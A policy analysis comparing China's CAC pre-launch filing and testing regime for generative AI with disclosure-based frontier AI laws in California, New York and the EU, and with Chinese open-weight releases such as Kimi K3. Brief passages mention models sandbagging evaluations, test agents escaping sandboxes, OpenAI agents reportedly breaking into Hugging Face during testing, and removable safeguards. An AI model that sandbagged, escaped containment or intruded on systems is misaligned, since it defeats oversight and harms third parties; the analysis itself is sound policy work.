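# Pre-launch approval in China and disclosure-based frontier AI laws in the West

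## Approval, disclosure and the stages at which a law can act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It learns from huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, code, answer questions or operate other software. Governments regulate these models mainly through pre-launch approval or disclosure. In China, a company may not open a generative AI service to the public until the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), have tested the model and accepted the company's filing. California, New York and the European Union mainly require developers to document how they handle severe risks, publish those documents or hand them over, and report serious incidents, but developers still decide when to release their models.

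China uses a form of launch approval, a rule or practice under which a service may not open until an authority has accepted it. Western rules are mostly disclosure laws, though approval has had Western supporters too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing, and that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences that would depend on testing before deployment. The American states that later passed laws chose disclosure.

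### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that often overlap. The first is pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a set of numbers called weights. Whoever has the weights has the model, so the obvious danger at this stage is theft, which can happen before launch. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) mentions strong cybersecurity during large training runs as a precaution that a law could require this early. The EU's rules cover this stage. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the European Commission as dating a model's life cycle from the start of the large pre-training run.

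Developers then refine the model, alternating between further training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from controlled tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in the real world, sometimes because the test questions were already in the training data. A model may also "sandbag", or perform below its real ability under evaluation. Testing can also cause harm when the model is an agent, a system that plans and acts through software tools. Testers confine agents to a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the outside world, but an agent that escapes is acting on real systems before the model's launch.

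The next stage is often internal use, when the developer uses the model within the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often used there first. Much of their work is AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the dangers as misuse, weak security and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and adds that insiders could exploit a powerful system with nobody outside the company watching. Policymakers have few ways to measure any of this because they see so little of it.

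Whether a law covers internal use of a model can depend on what "deploy" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word could mean more than public or commercial release. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), rules out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it sets separate duties for internal use. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can count as placing a model on the market without offering it to anyone, if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect people's rights.

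When a model is launched publicly as a service, users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), and the weights stay on the company's servers. Misuse now comes from outside, and safeguards don't stop all of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which got a model to break its own maker's policies. Still, the company can read the requests, filter the answers, cut off a user or shut down the whole service. A service is convenient to regulate because it has an operator with this control.

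Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies or switch them off. Users can also retrain the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Governments have hesitated to restrict this freedom because researchers and small firms benefit greatly from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which treats misuse of open weights as a shared international interest, calls for developers to test for the worst case before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. A developer can also publish weights without ever offering a public service such as a chatbot, in which case a law about services may not apply.

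A model's capabilities can keep changing after launch even if its weights stay the same, because people connect it to tools, give it memory, or let it reason for longer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A test at launch can therefore measure a weaker system than the one in use a year later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, would exempt a model from extra restrictions only if severe harm remained incredibly unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". This standard is sensible but hard to apply, since the tester has to guess at enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

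### To know, to delay, to refuse, to withdraw

Asking which of four powers an official holds under an AI law is more useful than calling the law strict or light, as people tend to do. Those labels give little information about what the official can do.

The power to know entitles an authority to information such as risk assessments, test results and incident reports. It can apply before a model's training ends. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will meet it, but this notice does not by itself stop training or release.

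The power to delay makes a developer wait for a set period or until it has completed some step. New York's law has a mild version. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a required share. This is a filing condition inside a disclosure law, although it resembles a licence. The developer only has to file the statement and pay, and no official has to find the model safe.

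An authority with the power to refuse can examine a model and block its launch. Chinese authorities have this power over services offered to the public. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted a similar power for the federal government. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Refusal and delay are easy to confuse because launch approval normally involves both. The service can't launch while the regulator tests it, and if the regulator never answers, the delay has the same effect as a refusal, but the developer is given no reasons.

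The power to withdraw lets an authority order a company to suspend a released model or take it off the market, as the European Commission may do under the AI Act and as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such an order works well when the company offers the model as a service. If the weights are open, the order can close the official download page and perhaps bind companies that host the model, but it has no effect on copies already on other people's computers. Refusing approval before release is therefore the last effective power an authority has over an open-weight model.

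Disclosure laws mostly give governments information, but they can also restrain developers. SB 53, for instance, requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which explains how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. Breaking a commitment in the framework therefore breaches the law, although the developer writes those commitments itself. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the general approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with. The evaluation gap partly supports this argument, because an official deciding whether to approve a model needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and existing tests do this badly. But the argument counts more against detailed rules than against a power to refuse approval,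 which a legislature could grant for emergencies without writing any technical standards.

### Training compute

California, New York and the EU use training compute to define which frontier models their disclosure laws cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 50,000 such chips would take between ten and eleven weeks to reach the 10^26 threshold in the two American laws. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely run at their peak.

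Engineers can also work the figure out from the design. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes to roughly 10^26. The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token, which is not true of all designs.

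This number appeals to legislators mainly because a developer has a compute budget before there is a model whose abilities anyone can test. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify the figure without learning the model's design, and that it rises with cost, so small firms and universities mostly fall below the threshold. They estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, compared with $7 million for a 10^25 run. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a worse model.

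Training compute is a crude measure of a model's danger, as its defenders agree. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but all of these relationships are loose. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter, with evaluations of the model itself used to determine what precautions it needs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise call compute "an imperfect proxy". The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, but the provider may argue that it doesn't, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold.

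A newer objection, raised by Ansari (2026) in *Beyond Training*, is that the thresholds ignore computation at the moment of use, although a model can gain a great deal from sampling many answers or reasoning at length. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes more when it answers. The second model would be a factor of 100 below the American threshold and a factor of ten below the European one. The numbers are hypothetical, but the thresholds do leave out this computation, and the omission matters most where compute alone determines who has any duties.

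Launch approval in China depends on whether a service is open to the public, regardless of the size of the training run. A company can need to file for a small public chatbot but not for a much larger model it uses only internally.

### Forbidden content and catastrophic risk

Different concerns help explain these differences in coverage. A central concern in China was forbidden content, meaning text or images that the state does not allow a service to produce, such as banned political speech. The output itself is the offence, and this concern explains why China requires approval before a service opens to the public.

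California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's law uses the same wording (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader and covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

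Forbidden content and catastrophic harm call for different evidence. An examiner can check for forbidden content by putting a few thousand questions to the model and counting the bad answers. A low count is informative because ordinary users will ask similar questions. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, since one success by one capable attacker may be enough, and that success may depend on tools or retraining the examiner never tried. Better evidence comes from hostile testing by experts and from uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model. Some answers, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, raise both concerns, but the legal tests still differ. California excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, whereas a censor has no reason to care whether a banned text is available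 elsewhere.

So a regime can be severe and still miss the harm that worries its neighbours.

### The question, and the law in December 2026

What each type of law can prevent depends on when it acts. The power to refuse a public launch cannot prevent an accident during testing, and a report that arrives after a model's weights are released cannot recall them. Three developments in 2026 provide concrete cases: Chinese companies' open-weight releases, the American suspension of Anthropic's two models, and a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were still being tested.

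China's regime is the oldest of the four, with binding interim measures on generative AI services in force since August 2023. The EU's AI Act is also binding, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce them with fines, and gave models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice that spells out those duties is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other adequate means. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has been enacted but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Registration for large developers is open, and the state's attorney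 general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

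## China: filing and security assessment before public launch

China's approval rule began as a form that companies could fill in after launch. It first appeared in rules that took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks search results or picks the next video in a feed. Article 24 gave a provider ten working days from the start of its service to file with the CAC online. The provider had to enter its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it meant to make public. Because the service was already running, officials could hardly use the filing to refuse a launch. Bit Wise, writing under a pseudonym in the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes the deadline as a sign that the drafters had a simple registration in mind.

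The duty fell only on services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", roughly, services through which people could spread opinions or organise. Regulators have used the same wording for generative AI. Article 27 also required these providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", but did not describe the assessment.

Chinese regulators issued rules in late 2022 on deep synthesis, their term for producing text, speech, music, images or virtual people with software. The rules took effect in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The rules repeated the earlier filing and security assessment duties and extended them to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website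 and once for its products for business customers.

In July 2023, the CAC and six other Chinese central government bodies issued rules specifically for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers whose services have public opinion properties or can mobilise people to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state provisions and to file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation rules. The Measures do not require the authorities to accept the filing before launch, and the older rules to which Article 17 refers allow providers to file up to ten working days after launch. Article 23 covers permits separately, and only where another law or regulation already requires one. A lawyer relying only on these texts would have wrongly advised a client to launch first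 and file within ten working days.

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so internal use needs no filing. Selling access through an API does not avoid the requirement, because Article 22 counts it as providing a service. Publishing a model's weights is a separate matter. Article 20 has the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

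### From the first form to the public list

Chinese lawyers describe the system that developed after 2023 as a dual filing system. A company normally starts with the algorithm filing, the online form from 2022, which Bit Wise's sources call relatively easy and largely a formality. Many products need only this filing. If the public will use the product, the authorities move on to the generative AI service filing, which is much harder. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. One of them said of its legal basis that "Practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

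The company submits a security self-assessment report, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. It then creates accounts so that the provincial cyberspace authority can test the model directly before launch. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had handed this testing to outside agencies, though Bit Wise could not find out which. Officials do not publish the questions the testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected them to focus mainly on content security.

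If the testers dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds, until the CAC is satisfied. Sources disagree about who makes the decision. Some said the provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said they only passed papers to the national CAC. Bit Wise suspects that this varied by province. The accounts also conflict on whether a company applies for the second filing or waits for the CAC to ask. At the end of the process, the service completes its filing with the national CAC, which periodically publishes lists of accepted filings. The provincial offices announce theirs as they come.

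A product that directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, only has to register with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of accepted filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It must then display the model's name and its filing or launch number where users can see it. This is a sensible way to save work if the concern is the model's output, because officials have already examined the model, but it is less sensible for a product that gives the model new tools and therefore new abilities.

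Oversight continues after launch. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault, and report to the authorities. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. Bit Wise also relays accounts of regular contact between the CAC and providers after launch, similar to the CAC's dealings with ordinary online platforms.

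The filing system's weak point is updates. Article 17 provides for changes to a filing, but the CAC recorded a change to only one in September and October 2026, when its list already had more than 1,100 services. Companies revise their models far more often than that, so most new versions must be going out under the old entries, even if companies tell the CAC about them privately.

### The 31 risks

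The tests are public. China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a first version in February 2024 as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The T in its number means it is a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing, registration and testing as intended uses, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are unsure how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so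 quickly.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting separatism, terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial, including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.
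- Seven concern the rights of other people, from defamation and privacy to physical and mental health.
- Two apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or critical infrastructure, and cover content that is grossly inaccurate or of no use to the user.

A provider builds banks of test questions around these risks. The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose which risks the remaining questions cover. It must refresh the bank at least once a month. Assessors draw samples from these banks.

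| What they check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
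| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test checks that the model doesn't refuse all political questions, which a developer afraid of the censor would otherwise be tempted to make it do. The questions it has to answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. An acceptable model has to discuss these subjects in the approved way.

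A pass mark of 90% allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. The finished service also has filters, and the standard requires a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. For a service on a phone, where the conversation may never reach the company's servers, part of that filtering moves onto the device, which must also keep safety logs.

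The 31 risks do not include help with making weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or a model's escape from human control. An examiner could probably classify a nerve agent recipe under terrorism, national security or the residual entry for other illegal content, but that would assess the model's answer, not its capabilities. The model tests include no uplift studies and do not examine what a model does when given tools. The standard addresses hacking only as a threat to the model, requiring developers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and monitor inputs for attacks. Newer Chinese work on severe risks is not part of these tests.

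### One answer in 10,000

Even if the examiners added dangerous capabilities to the list, the sample would be too small for rare ones. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 on average, and that the sampled answers are independent of one another. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in a sample of 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or just under 10%. In nine tests out of ten the examiners would see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, they would need about 30,000 answers. A public service that gives a million answers a day would meanwhile produce about 100 of the dangerous kind daily.

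Finding one bad answer in 1,000 would not change the result, because that is a failure rate of 0.1% and the limit is 10%. The pass mark gives every failure the same weight, so an insulting remark about someone's home province counts as much as working instructions for a poison.

The sample works well for a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot generally gives acceptable answers. A model that fails on 8% of the questions in the bank would pass a test of 1,000 about 99 times in 100, while one that fails on 12% would pass only about 3 times in 100. Even a much larger sample of the same kind might not help with catastrophic harms, because the calculation assumes that ordinary test questions can trigger the behaviour at all.

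### Counting acceptances

Bit Wise reports that the CAC had accepted 190 services by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, which implies 302 at the end of 2024. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives a total of 988 by 30 June 2026, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 in July and August. The latest figures are in the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026.

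| Date | Services filed with the national CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Local registrations grew faster, with 224 in those two months compared with 330 in all of 2025.

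These numbers don't show whether the process is strict or lenient. The CAC publishes only the filings it accepts, and there is no count of applications from which to calculate a rejection rate. The closest substitute is an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise, that China had 305 models in May 2024 and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. The rest can't be counted as refusals, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to open a service to the public.

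There may be no refusals to count. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Some companies repeat this for a long time, and for a start-up with limited money, a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. Bit Wise expected some companies to respond by concentrating on business customers, or by launching abroad first while they waited for Chinese officials to finish the assessment.

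### Two waits, at Baidu and at Apple

Individual cases are more informative about delay than the totals, but they need careful reading. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August. The Interim Measures took effect only on 15 August, 16 days before the launch. For the first 152 days, the government was still working out its rules or had not yet begun to apply them. An April 2023 draft had pointed to a different assessment, which dated from 2018 and also involved the police. The 168 days are therefore a poor guide to how long a review takes now, though the case is good evidence that a large company held back its public launch until the state was ready.

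Apple waited much longer. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, was missing from China from the start, and Apple needed Chinese partners to offer it there. It announced a deal with Alibaba in February 2025. *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*, a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report carried by The Standard, says that by June their applications had stalled at the CAC because of tension between China and the United States. The claim rests on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Apple and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. If those people are right, the delay had little to do with the model's output, and the CAC (or someone above it) was using an AI safety procedure as leverage in a trade dispute. The published rules would not prevent this, because they set no deadline for the CAC to answer.

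Apple Intelligence features once reached Chinese users by mistake before any approval, and Apple quickly withdrew them, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval*. This suggests that the software was close to ready before Apple had approval, but Wallstreetcn (2026) reported in July that Apple still had compliance and technical problems to solve, such as its reliance on Google's image search.

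The same report dates the CAC's acceptance to 8 July 2026. A week later the CAC published a list of seven phone services, which included this one and those of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi. These were the first models made specifically for smartphones that the regulator had cleared, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) describes the July decision as an initial clearance, after which Apple needed another for a consumer launch. The second clearance involved the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that in October the ministry's records showed a renewed licence for the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding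 phone, with a filing number for the language model on it. The number contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date. They can't simply mark the day Apple first applied if the Financial Times's sources were right, because the applications were already stuck before 16 June 2025.

An open test version was due on 4 November 2026, with the regular release planned for December, according to AppleInsider's *Two years later, Apple Intelligence makes its way to China* (2026). The test version was due 119 days after the CAC's acceptance, which itself followed a wait of a year or more. The CAC probably accounts for most of the total wait, but Apple's unfinished work and the second ministry also contributed, and the public record does not show how much time each added.

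### Services that skip the filing

The Interim Measures' penalties for launching without approval are mild at first. Article 21 refers to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and where those contain no applicable provision, it provides for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the violation. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

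In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, including failure to file or register. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that in the first phase, whose results the CAC announced on 6 July, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, along with 26,000 accounts and over six million pieces of illegal content. The campaign's other targets included weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The CAC did not break the total down, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 14,000 cases involved failure to file, or what "dealt with" meant in each case.

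Even so, 14,000 is more than ten times the number of services that had completed a filing. Many of these products were presumably small, and some may have needed only local registration, but plenty of AI products still seem to reach the Chinese public without the attention Apple got.

App stores may matter more than penalties in getting developers to comply. During the campaign, Huawei added a check for filing and labelling to its store. A small developer can ignore the regulator for a while, but it would struggle to reach users without app stores.

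### Registration or licence

Bit Wise cites two well-known scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang relies on lawyers' observation that many AI firms are now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence first. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration as licensing, withholding acceptance "until they felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models".

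Zhang's reading fits the texts better. Article 17 creates a filing duty, and Article 23 treats permits as separate. Zhang's description also fits the lighter path, in which a local office registers applications built on filed models. This path accounts for 955 of the 2,200 products on the two lists, or about 43%.

For a company that wants to open its own model to the public, though, the evidence favours Sheehan's view. Officials get access before launch and can have the model retrained as often as they like, and the service does not open until they accept the result. Bit Wise also concluded after the interviews that regulators can block a service if they are unhappy with its content controls or other safety matters, but Sheehan commented on a draft of that article, so it is not wholly independent of his view. Apple's case is independent and supports the same conclusion. Apple had great wealth,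 a Chinese partner and software that worked well enough to go live when it was released by accident, yet it still waited for the CAC, which it would have had little reason to do if the process were only a registration.

The lawyers gave these accounts in the spring of 2024 and warned even then that one company's experience might not match another's three months later. One of them said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering sorting models by risk so that fewer would need the full procedure. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing and lower its cost to companies. Since then the tests have become a national standard, hundreds of applications have gone through local registration, and the monthly number of acceptances has risen. The rounds of correction may well be shorter or fewer now, at least for companies that have been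 through them before. There is no sign that the CAC has given up the power to withhold acceptance, and in 2026 it extended the procedure to models that run on phones.

On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could explicitly make the approval a licence, with deadlines and a right of appeal, or it could leave the CAC with its current discretion.

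## Chinese open-weight models: what launch approval does not reach

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Eleven days later it uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), a Jamestown Foundation article. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time.

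China's filing rules apply to the chatbot and API that Moonshot offers to the public in mainland China. They do not cover training or internal use. They also do not cover posting the weights for download, because a set of files is not a service. A Chinese company that builds a public app on the downloaded weights has to file or register, but a company in Brazil can build the same app without dealing with the CAC.

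DeepSeek also released open weights for its reasoning model in January 2025 and later for V4. It helped draft the national standard that Chinese officials use to test chatbots, but no Chinese rule required it to run those tests on weights meant only for download.

The filing has an indirect effect abroad. If a company publishes the weights it retrained to satisfy the testers, foreign users get the results of that training too. The retraining mostly affects political content, and users with enough computing power can undo it with further training.

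### What British and American testers found in K3

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber abilities on 23 July, four days before the model's weights came out. On one set of tasks, which involved writing exploits (programs that use a known software flaw to attack a system), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average.

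The team also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways, because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

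One success in ten says little about the true success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate really is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A company that hosts a model might notice a user's first few attempts at misuse and close the account, but someone who runs the weights on private machines can keep trying.

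K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and probably overstate the difference in what an ordinary attacker could get from each. K3's safeguards are also easier to get rid of, because users who have the weights can remove them, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes.

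The Chinese security assessment includes no comparable test. The British and American governments had test results before the weights were published, but no legal way to act on them. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal means of controlling published weights. An American rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. It did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

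### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote the day after K3's launch that he was surprised Beijing still let companies release such capable models openly. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, offers several explanations in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He starts from the fact that the Chinese government could stop these releases by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable.

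This inference is stronger because some part of the government was clearly already considering the matter. Reuters reported on 7 July, nine days before K3's launch, that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Moonshot was not among the companies named.

Webster thinks openness has benefited China greatly by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, bringing start-ups attention and investment, and undercutting American companies' prices. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites a ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one company can download a model many times.

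Webster also considers what might frighten officials enough to stop the releases. Webster doubts that dissidents could use open models against the Communist Party, a risk outsiders often raise, because the state already watches Chinese platforms closely, users have to verify their identity, and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware. Hardware is an obstacle for a dissident in China but less of one for a criminal elsewhere. Stored at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is far beyond a home computer, but a criminal abroad could rent the chips for a few days.

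Webster worries more about cyberattacks on China, but argues that Chinese systems were already vulnerable to states such as the US, and that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. The need for skill is the weaker part of this argument, because agents can do more and more of the skilled work. Once testers had given K3 access to the network, it completed its one successful attack without human help. Some people probably want to attack Chinese companies but can't yet do it well, and they gain the most from such a model.

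Webster's most interesting explanation is that China benefits from being behind in AI. If a new generation of models turns out to be dangerous, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to block its own companies' next releases or require specific precautions. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July, before any Chinese lab had reported a similar incident.

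But the warning time may be short. Webster cites a Silicon Valley consensus that open Chinese models are about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found roughly that gap for cyber abilities in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public models on general benchmarks in early December. In three months, a ministry could call a few companies, but it would hardly have time to design a test for a danger that nobody had anticipated. The lag also gives no protection against a danger that the Americans miss because of safeguards on their own models, but that appears when people who download a Chinese model remove its safeguards.

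Cheung and Wang put more weight on China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, and that this put it two years behind. If a company has too few chips to serve the whole world, it makes sense to let others run the model on theirs and improve it. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they have. This explanation fits the behaviour of companies with more resources. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through an API. But Alibaba resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from outside hosts, so computing power can't be the only reason companies publish weights.

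Cheung and Wang also cite sovereignty. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason for the state to want Chinese institutions to have the weights, but it doesn't explain why the weights should be public, since Moonshot could give K3 to the Chinese military without posting it on an American website.

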